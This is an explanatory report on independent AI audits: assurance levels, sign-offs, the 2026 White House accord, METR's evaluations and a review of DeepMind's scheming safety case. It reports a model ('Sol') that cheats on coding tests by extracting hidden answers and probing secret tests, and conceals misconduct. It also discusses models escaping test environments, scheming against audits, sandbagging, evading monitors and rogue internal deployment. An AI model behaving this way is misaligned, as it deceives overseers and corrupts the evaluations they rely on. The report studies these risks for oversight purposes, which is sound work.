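# Independent AI audits: whether auditors catch errors, and what their sign-off should permit

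## What an AI audit is and what a sign-off says

In an AI audit, an outside body (the auditor) systematically checks the claims, systems or practices of a company that builds AI models (the developer) against stated criteria. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains all get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI does. Most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and public products. When a developer does open its private records, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and it has considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what the auditor publishes.

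Other people then act on the result. A board decides whether to release the model, a hospital decides whether to buy it, and an insurer decides what premium to charge. A court may later ask whether the developer took proper care. Reliance means basing any such decision on the auditor's conclusion. Many people who rely on an audit will have read at most a summary of it.

### Four jobs that go by the same name

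Testing a model means giving it tasks and recording what it does, for instance whether it can write working attack code. The results are only observations until someone sets a criterion for passing or failing.

An auditor verifies a developer's claim, such as "our filter blocks 98 percent of requests for help with hacking", by checking it against logs, records and new trials. Even if the claim is true, it may have been the wrong one to check.

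An audit of an organisation covers the people and procedures around the model, including who can switch off a safeguard, how hard it would be to steal the model, and whether a safety team's objection reaches the person who decides. Brundage and colleagues want audits to work at this level because a model can do harm inside the company without any public release. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), an early overview of the field from a group that tests models for deception and dangerous capabilities, had already listed five objects an auditor might examine: the AI system's behaviour and inner workings, the design of its training, the plan for deploying it, security, and governance. A clean result on one of these is weak evidence about the other four. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to check one component in isolation and draw a conclusion about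 the whole.

Certification checks a product or company against a published standard, and the certificate covers only what that standard covers. One recent American scheme pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1. SOC 2 is an accountant's examination of a service company's controls over security and related matters. AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) and involves retesting every quarter. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the scheme a promising step but adds that better methods cannot make up for unqualified assessors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the question.

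### One audit, from contract to release

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a coding agent in April and hires an auditor to check its safeguards against criminal hacking.

An audit starts with a contract that fixes the fee, the criteria, the access and the right to publish. The contract also fixes most of the stated scope, which is the audit report's record of which model version, safeguards, uses and risks the auditor examined, on which dates and from what evidence. Suppose the parties agree to cover the version of 3 March, the filter that blocks hacking requests, and the public chat product. They leave out the version that business customers connect to their own tools and the one that the developer's staff use without the filter. There may be good reasons for both omissions, such as having only six weeks for the audit. But Desai warns that customers can mistake a narrow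 favourable report for a broad endorsement, and she would also want to know whether the audit firm had helped to design the controls it is now checking.

Then the developer grants access. At the most basic level, the auditor types requests into the product as any customer could. Deeper access might include logs, training records, the model's internals and interviews with staff. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's organisation and can have still more access, close to an employee's. Brundage and colleagues argue that access should grow with the scope of the audit and the confidence it is supposed to give. They suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

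The auditor in our case makes 300 attempts to get attack code past the filter, and four succeed. It sends a draft to the developer.

Brundage and colleagues think companies should have a structured chance to correct factual errors in the draft without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. This is easy to apply to a wrong version number. It is much harder when the developer replies that two of the four successes needed "unrealistic" skill and should not be counted, because that could be either a correction of fact or an argument about the result. Desai describes the same pressure when a developer disputes a vulnerability the auditor has found, or pushes to narrow the scope afterward. Auditors have a reason to give in if they hope to be hired again the next year.

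An audit often produces two documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. It also proposes that auditors state validity conditions, which are facts that must stay true for the conclusion to hold, because a change to the model or the software around it can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days.

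Finally, the developer decides whether to release the system. The auditor has no vote unless a contract or a law gives it one.

### Finding, opinion, approval

Three different sentences could appear at the end of that report.

In a finding, the auditor reports what it did and observed, for example, "Between 3 and 14 March we made 300 attempts, and four produced working attack code."

An auditor gives an opinion by judging findings against a criterion: "In our opinion the filter met the criterion of blocking at least 98 percent of attempts." This takes judgement because it generalises from the 300 attempts tested to the filter as a whole, and that inference is less certain than it looks. Four of the 300 attempts succeeded, so the auditor saw the filter block 98.7 percent. But a filter that truly let through 2.5 percent of attempts, and so failed the criterion, would still show four successes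 or fewer in about one audit out of eight.

"The developer may release the agent" is an approval, and neither of the other sentences implies it. Someone has to decide whether 98 percent is good enough, what the product is worth to its users, how bad the remaining attacks could be, and what to do about uses the auditor never examined. The auditor may have no evidence on any of these, and the developer may itself have written the 98 percent criterion.

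In this report, a sign-off is the auditor's published or contractual conclusion that stated criteria were met. It is therefore an opinion, but readers can easily mistake it for an approval when it comes shortly before a launch.

### How sure the auditor claims to be

AI auditors are starting to borrow the terms accountants use for the strength of an opinion. Under ISAE 3000, the main international standard for assurance work outside historical financial statements, a practitioner can offer two levels of assurance.

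Reasonable assurance is the higher level. The accountant gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states the conclusion positively, as in "in our opinion, the controls operated effectively in all material respects." "Material" means large enough to affect the decisions of the people who use the report. The profession describes this level as high but not absolute, so the accountant does not promise that nothing is wrong.

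Limited assurance rests on less work, often mainly enquiries and analysis of the figures, and the accountant words the conclusion negatively, stating that nothing has come to their attention that causes them to believe the controls were ineffective. The value of that statement depends on how thoroughly the accountant looked. American accountants call the higher level an examination and the lower one a review, and SOC 2 is an examination. AI auditing has no settled equivalent yet, although Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four assurance levels.

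The negative form at least distinguishes "we found no problem" from "there is no problem". Suppose that none of the 300 attempts had succeeded. A filter that fails once in every hundred attempts would block all 300 about 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300), so the auditor can fairly rule out failure rates much above 1 percent. But a filter that fails once in a thousand attempts would block all 300 about three times in four. If criminals make 100,000 attempts in a month, that filter lets about a hundred through. This assumes that the auditor's attempts resemble the criminals'. If the criminals have a trick that the auditor did not think of, the 300 attempts are no evidence about it.

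Some faults, such as a concealed tendency to deceive, are either present or absent, and for these the calculation is different. Suppose an informed observer puts the chance of such a fault at 30 percent before the audit, and the audit would find the fault half the time if it were present. After a clean report, the chance is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18 percent. That is much lower than 30 percent but still too high to ignore. A reader who doesn't know how often the auditor finds such faults cannot do this calculation.

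Apollo Research argued in 2023 that audits can be worth having without catching every flaw, but that they also risk creating false confidence, partly because tests of behaviour cannot guarantee safety.

### The White House Accord

These distinctions began to matter in practice on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models got out of test environments and into other people's systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had reported four such cases, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The accord was also a change of course for the administration. According to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety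 measures* (Eastland, 2026), officials had distrusted the likely outside reviewers on ideological grounds, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

The accord has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the model itself.
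2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees to it that the company fixes what they identify.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the accord's text, which has an outside auditor assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". On a plain reading this is a modest job, because an auditor could do it without forming any view on whether a model is safe to release. "As intended" presumably means as the developer intended. If a company designs a monitor to catch half of all break-in attempts and it catches half, the monitor is operating as intended. Accountants treat whether a control is suitably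 designed as a separate question from whether it operates effectively, and the accord's wording covers only the second. Yet Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, wrote the next day that the controls and audits should give people more confidence that the technology "will work as intended", which extends the claim from the controls to the technology itself.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the text specifies no auditor, auditor qualifications, test of independence, method, duty to publish, supervising agency or penalty. The text also has no rule on what the board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. Desai worries that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of vastly different rigour.

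Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts it as a strength of the accord that developers can choose auditors that have no government licence, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break a public promise. Such enforcement would be limited, because a promise this vague is hard to break. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Dario Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Firmer rules may come from the states or Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), points to safety audits in Illinois, new California laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that includes independent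 evaluation.

On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, when their board committees should also have met, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor could therefore be under contract a month before the standards exist. The White House also now describes the auditor as someone hired "to monitor model safety", which is a much larger task than the original one of checking whether controls operate as intended. A customer who hears in 2027 that a model "has an external auditor under the accord" will not know which of these tasks the auditor did.

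Before relying on such an audit, people therefore need to know whether the auditor will find a fault if there is one, and what others may do on the basis of the report. One position is that accredited auditors who work to common standards can become as trusted as financial auditors. Another is that auditors should publish what they find and approve nothing, so that the decision to release stays with the people accountable for it. The most distrustful position is that an audit misleads the public when the developer sets its scope, controls the auditor's access and pays for the work, no matter how capable the auditor is.

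## The case for relying on accredited auditors

The fullest case for trusting outside auditors comes from Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024. He is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which has more than 40 co-authors, and he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). This nonprofit wants every leading developer to undergo audits but does not want to become an audit firm. One of its funders is the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that would gain from a market in audits. Brundage reports in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's money.

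### Why outsiders need someone to look for them

Brundage and colleagues think developers can't publish everything customers and regulators would need to judge a system for themselves, and that secrecy is often justified. A detailed account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon would itself help that person, and a full description of a safeguard shows criminals how to get around it. Some of the riskiest systems also never reach the public, because the developer uses them only internally or gives selected customers a version with fewer restrictions. Even with access to the training logs, a customer such as a hospital would not know how to read them.

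A developer's own staff work for a company that wants to release the product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or to approve a model in time for a launch. They cite Boeing, which was certifying 96 percent of the 737 MAX's parts itself before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator inside the company, and in internal surveys 39 percent reported undue pressure from management. Even without such pressure, people who have worked together on a system for a year tend to share blind spots.

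So AI companies need to be checked by someone who has an insider's access but doesn't share the company's interests. Other industries routinely employ such people. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, quotes Brundage's example of a vacuum cleaner, whose battery an independent laboratory has tested to make sure it doesn't catch fire. Brundage argues that the case for such checks doesn't depend on any particular view about AI catastrophe, because if AI is a technology like electricity, it should get the checks that electrical goods get, and if it is more dangerous, the case is stronger.

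Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision to government auditors, because they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI and because agencies struggle to hire and keep specialists at the pace of the industry. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, give governments a larger part. They compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and found that public bodies generally did more of the auditing where the risks were severe and uncertain and the information was sensitive, as in nuclear cybersecurity. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals, and that private firms handle governance audits, security audits and tests from the outside. Their study did not measure which arrangement catches more faults.

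### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The levels don't measure how safe the developer is, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

**AAL-1, limited assurance,** takes from a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditor sends requests to several versions of the model, reads the reasoning it writes out before answering, and can switch off its filters. The developer also provides some private documents and a few interviews. The auditor accepts most of what the company says about itself without checking it, including how it trained the model. The auditor might conclude that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". An audit at this level can expose a dangerous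 ability that standard tests bring out, or a glaring gap between a policy and the documents, but it will not reveal an ability that takes unusual skill to draw out, or a second system that nobody mentioned. The six-week check of a coding agent's filter in the earlier example would be roughly an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues admit that people in some other professions would not call this an audit.

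**AAL-2, moderate assurance,** takes months at least and covers company practice as well as one or more systems. The auditor now gets partial views of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and the unredacted safety case (the developer's structured argument that the system is safe). The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments, and checks that the model under examination is the one customers get. It can then report that the developer's test results hold up and that staff followed the release procedure. It still assumes that the areas it sampled are typical of the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving it. An audit at this level should find carelessness and cherry-picked results but would probably miss a sophisticated fraud.

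**AAL-3, high assurance,** involves a relationship lasting several years. The auditor has full access to every model, may examine any decision or system, reads internal messages about safety, and monitors continuously. The auditor could state that the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Anyone relying on that statement must still trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the several auditors is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues say that someone who expected the company to exploit every chance to cheat would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

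**AAL-4, very high assurance,** is for that person. It is modeled on arms-control treaty inspections and could be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Verification is continuous and uses several methods: teams with no shared dependencies make unannounced visits, computer chips produce cryptographic records of what they have run, inspectors take some chips apart to look for tampering, and whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. The auditor could then determine whether a company had kept to agreed limits, even if the company had tried hard to hide a violation. Evasion should succeed only through a wholly new method or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

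Brundage and colleagues guess that AAL-1 costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the levels above that several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, but in January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if large investments began soon.

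Both levels of audit available today, AAL-1 and AAL-2, therefore depend on the developer's honesty. At these levels, an auditor is a reasonable safeguard against a developer's mistakes but a poor one against deliberate deception. A model might also mislead the auditor on its own. Brundage and colleagues wrote that there seemed to be "at least a few months" before AI systems could scheme in sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. That minimum has now passed, so the paper no longer gives a reason to assume that today's models can't do this, though it doesn't follow that they can.

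### Checking the auditors

An auditor with deep access can still be incompetent or too friendly with the company it audits, which is why much of the proposal concerns who may audit and who checks the auditors.

Accreditation would come in tiers. Every accredited auditor would need a basic qualification in AI systems, audit method and ethics, and could add endorsements in fields such as biosecurity or information security. Firms would earn accreditation through their qualified staff and their quality management. People without the credential could still do limited technical work, which matters because there are so few specialists. Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated evaluation organisations employ a few hundred people on frontier AI, and they hope to draw in academics. Brundage told Kahn that he imagines teams with staff from an audit firm, a security-testing company and an AI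 safety nonprofit, plus perhaps a professor. One lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit.

A body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, would oversee the auditors. The PCAOB sets standards for the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work and disciplines them. The AI version would be a nonprofit that pays better than a government agency, though government would have the final say over its standards. The nonprofit could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation, and could give a finished audit to a second auditor with the same access to check the conclusion. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to keep the industry from capturing it.

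Other rules are meant to keep auditors from going easy on developers. A developer that can approach five auditors and hire the most lenient one will get a lenient audit even if the other four are excellent. Brundage and colleagues would make this harder with standard contract terms, so that an auditor can't win business by accepting less access or giving up the right to publish. They would also ban payment that depends on the result and require auditors to disclose their financial ties. Cooling-off periods would stop people from moving straight from a developer to the firm that audits it, or back. Because experts are scarce, they would make an exception to let a developer's recent employee work on a narrow technical question, but not lead the audit.

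Other professions often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when a single client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees, but this rule fits AI badly. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers, each paying the same, would get almost 17 percent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a higher threshold, or auditors who also have clients outside frontier AI. They would prefer that an insurer, a regulator's fund or an industry levy pay for audits, and they wanted progress towards such a system by the end of 2026. But they require outside payment only from AAL-3 upwards, so at the levels available now the developer can still pay the auditor.

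Proposals of this kind have been around for years. OpenAI's *Improving verifiability in AI development* summarises an earlier multi-author report that called for a task force on how to conduct and fund outside audits. In December 2023 a new professional association planned a code of conduct, training and eventually certification for algorithm auditors, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has since published its first standard, AEF-1, on matters such as conflicts of interest and access. Brundage, whose AVERI colleagues helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard".

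In September 2026, California's governor signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts to advise on what should count as an adequate audit. At the federal level, who would license the auditors and who would pay them were still open questions in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Nobody yet has the power to inspect a frontier AI audit and revoke a careless auditor's credential, and that power is supposed to make the rest of the system trustworthy.

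### What an imperfect audit is worth

Defenders of auditing can grant all this and reply that a flawed audit still beats none.

Part of the case for auditors is that they can deter developers from taking shortcuts even if they miss most of them. Suppose a developer could save $10 million by skipping a safety test, but would lose $50 million in business if customers found out. If an auditor has a 30 percent chance of exposing the omission, the expected loss is $15 million, which is more than the developer would save. But if exposure costs only $20 million, the expected loss falls to $6 million and skipping the test is profitable. Deterrence therefore depends on what happens after the auditor finds a problem. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast that outside testers cannot change how companies behave unless other tools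 back them up.

An audit also gives a second chance to catch faults. Brundage and colleagues note that the British and American government institutes that test models before release have found problems that developers then fixed. This shows that outsiders find some faults, but not what share they find. Imagine that a system has 100 faults and the developer's tests find 60. If the auditor finds half of the remaining 40, 20 remain undetected. If the auditor mostly repeats the developer's tests, it might find only a tenth of the 40, leaving 36 undetected. This is a good reason for auditors to choose their own methods and measures instead of confirming the developer's, as Brundage and colleagues demand.

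The benefit could disappear if the developer tested less carefully because it expected an audit. In this example, the number of faults the developer finds would have to fall from 60 to 20 to cancel the benefit of the better auditor, but only from 60 to 55 to cancel the benefit of the auditor who repeats the developer's tests. A weak audit can therefore leave everyone worse off than no audit, and outsiders may not be able to tell it from a strong one.

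The last part of the reply is that auditors learn. An auditor who has seen a weakness at three developers can recognise it at a fourth, and Brundage and colleagues point out that food testing had a century to mature. But auditors learn only if they discover what they missed. Everyone finds out when a company whose accounts passed an audit goes bankrupt, but an AI auditor may never hear of a rare fault in a model if it causes no visible disaster. Repeat audits would help. So would publishing how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, as Brundage and colleagues propose, though two auditors with the same blind spot will agree and both be wrong.

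### How far the comparison with accountants holds

Brundage and colleagues compare a system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model, to a company's financial statements, and the developer's safeguards to a company's internal controls. They concede that frontier AI has no audit criteria that are both generally accepted and sufficiently detailed. Accountants judge financial statements against detailed rules that many companies share, while developers write system cards however they like.

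A July 2026 law made Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor must assess the developer's "internal controls", a term the Act does not define, as DLA Piper (2026) notes. The law also refers to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the field still has to strengthen its methods to meet them.

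The measurements are unsettled too. In Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* (2024), the technology chief of EY, one of the four biggest accounting firms, said he expected AI audits to resemble a bank's risk management more than a certifying mark, because he didn't know how anyone would technically produce the mark. Researchers raised similar doubts more than two years later in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said it was very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel of Stanford, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, described evaluators' move from single models to systems of several interacting agents as "a mess."

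Finance also offers many failures to learn from. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, so the firm was partly checking work it had helped to design. Reformers later restricted such combinations and created the PCAOB, whose inspectors still report shortcomings in audits. Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, thinks credit rating agencies are a better precedent for AI. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* recounts that before the 2008 crash, banks paid these agencies to grade packages of loans, and took their business to a more compliant agency when one refused the top grade. Government certification of the agencies did not help, because the penalties came about a decade later and were too small to threaten them. An AI overseer would have to work much faster, since the model in question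 may be obsolete within a year.

Brundage and colleagues answer that they want AI to copy finance's institutions and avoid its mistakes before it has a scandal like Enron, not to treat finance as an ideal. Until audit criteria exist, auditors can hold a developer to its own published commitments, existing law and the better practices of its competitors. The overseer would fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change with the technology. Audits would carry assurance levels so that readers know how little a modest one proves. Brundage and colleagues also warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners.

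Information security already has experienced auditors and established tests, and a competent outsider can find out whether staff followed a release procedure by reading the records and talking to the people involved. Accreditation would help a customer judge an auditor's conclusions on such matters. It would help much less with a conclusion that a model will not deceive its users, because a credential can only show that the auditor knows the field's methods, and nobody has shown that those methods work for that question.

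## The case for auditors who report findings but approve nothing

On this view, outside auditors should publish what they found, how they interpret it and how sure they are. The developer or a public authority then decides whether to release the model, and whoever wants to release it has to show that it is safe enough.

Auditors who only report their findings face less pressure from developers. If an auditor's refusal could stop a launch worth billions of dollars, the developer would have even more reason to dispute the findings and to look for a more lenient auditor next time. However, a developer can ignore a report more easily than a refusal.

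Measurements of AI models are also often too uncertain to support a yes-or-no decision. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests models for dangerous abilities, encountered this problem in June 2026.

### One test, three results

On 26 June METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to release as its flagship model. OpenAI had given METR the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably with fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI supplied a guide to running the model as a coding agent and updated some of its earlier answers to METR about risks inside the company.

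METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and elsewhere it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests were. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

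The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is almost seven weeks of work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years.

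One set of results can give such different answers because the success rate depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent (three out of six) if the evaluator discards the four cheating attempts. When METR discarded attempts, it was also left with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

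The best method depends on the question. METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, suits a customer who wants honest work. But it may understate what the model could do if it tried, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. For a safety decision, it therefore gives the least cautious of the three answers. Counting every cheat as a success may instead credit the model with tasks it can't do.

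METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Under a hypothetical rule allowing the release of any model with a time horizon below 50 hours, an auditor who had to sign off on Sol would have passed it using the first method and failed it using either of the others. A customer who saw only the certificate would not have known that the result depended on the choice of method.

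### What METR concluded anyway

METR still gave an opinion. It did not believe Sol could fully automate AI research and development, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this opinion on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

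This is a reasonable inference, because a model that could really do seven weeks of work unaided would probably have stood out on other tests as well. But the other scores came from OpenAI, and a trend is a poor guide to whether the next model will break it. METR later found signs of such a change at Anthropic. It estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR's staff also reported that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Evaluators may therefore have to rely on the trend more often as it becomes less dependable.

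METR also took some reassurance from Sol's bad behaviour. OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misconduct, and had told METR about it, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. Transformer questioned this, citing a finding from Apollo Research, which had also tested Sol. Sol was far less likely than its predecessor to mention that it was being tested. It may have noticed less often, or it may have become better at keeping quiet. The incidents OpenAI caught show that its monitoring works some of the time, but not how many others it missed. METR acknowledged part of this problem, warning that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

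METR noted in a footnote that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, and that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said the review had changed none of its conclusions, but it told readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public could rely on METR to provide.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI stated in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* that Sol did not reach even the "High" threshold for self-improvement, which is lower than "Critical". METR's conclusion covered only the Critical threshold, so it did not confirm OpenAI's stronger claim. OpenAI also said that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risks from Sol's abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. METR's tests of software skills could not show whether that was true, and METR did not claim that they could.

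### Assessing companies over a period

METR wrote its evaluation of Sol for a launch, when readers most easily mistake an opinion for an approval. One remedy is to stop timing reports to launches.

METR has argued that testing before public release suits products that mainly endanger the people who buy them, such as cars, but comes too late for harm an AI model does inside the company that built it. It therefore announced a plan in November 2025 to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into public reports on the industry (METR, 2025).

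METR tried this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which confidential facts METR could disclose. METR did not need the companies' approval for the public report it wrote next. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

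METR's report covers only whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR drew on its own tests, information from the companies, published research and an exercise in which a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and tried to defeat the software that monitors its agents. The report does not cover, for example, misuse by criminals or whether a particular product is reliable enough for a hospital.

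METR's report would be hard to mistake for permission to release something. Its conclusions describe the industry during four weeks that had already passed, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so none of them could easily use the report to advertise a product.

But the same features make the report less useful for decisions about a particular model. METR published it on 19 May, nine weeks after the window closed, and tentatively planned the next one for late 2026. A model finished in April falls between the two. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) calls periodic assessment much more promising for risks from misaligned models than assessing a single model at its public release. METR is judging its own project, and it makes the claim only for that type of risk. A developer about to sell a new model would still need to check that model.

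### Safety cases

Neither of these METR projects required a developer to prove anything. When METR couldn't measure Sol's time horizon, it turned to other evidence and gave its best guess. Under a strict burden of proof, OpenAI would have had to respond to the failed measurement by finding better evidence or holding the model back.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which a developer sets out its argument, called a safety case, that a system is safe enough before a major decision. An independent party reviews the argument, and a board or regulator uses both the argument and the review to decide. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise.

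In a safety case, the developer has to state an objective, argue that the system meets it, give evidence for each step and specify where the argument applies. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. The developer must write a new safety case once the model has improved by more than the sketch allows for.

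No practical number of trials could show that a risk is that small. So the developer needs an argument that covers untested situations, for example that every route to disaster requires an ability the model lacks.

Google DeepMind used an argument of this kind in a 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm inside the company only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind then presented tests to show that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

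People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it, so in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, apart from a clarification at the start and an opportunity for DeepMind to comment on a draft.

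The reviewers first attacked the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and nobody had hidden anything. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the better example. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers had set their own threshold of $1 billion for financial losses. Knight Capital's loss was well below that, while CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

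Barrett and colleagues then found that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

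These findings show that the argument needed repair before anyone relied on it for an important decision, not that Gemini was dangerous. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had ever used the argument for such a decision. Their review took about four person-months and used only public documents, which was possible because DeepMind had published its reasoning step by step, giving them specific claims to challenge. METR (2026) has done similar work on Anthropic's risk arguments and published both the original and an updated version of one review.

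A safety case also applies only to the use it describes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers whether a customer called RobotCorp could build on DeepMind's case. The case was of limited use to RobotCorp, partly because it assumed the human oversight that exists inside Google.

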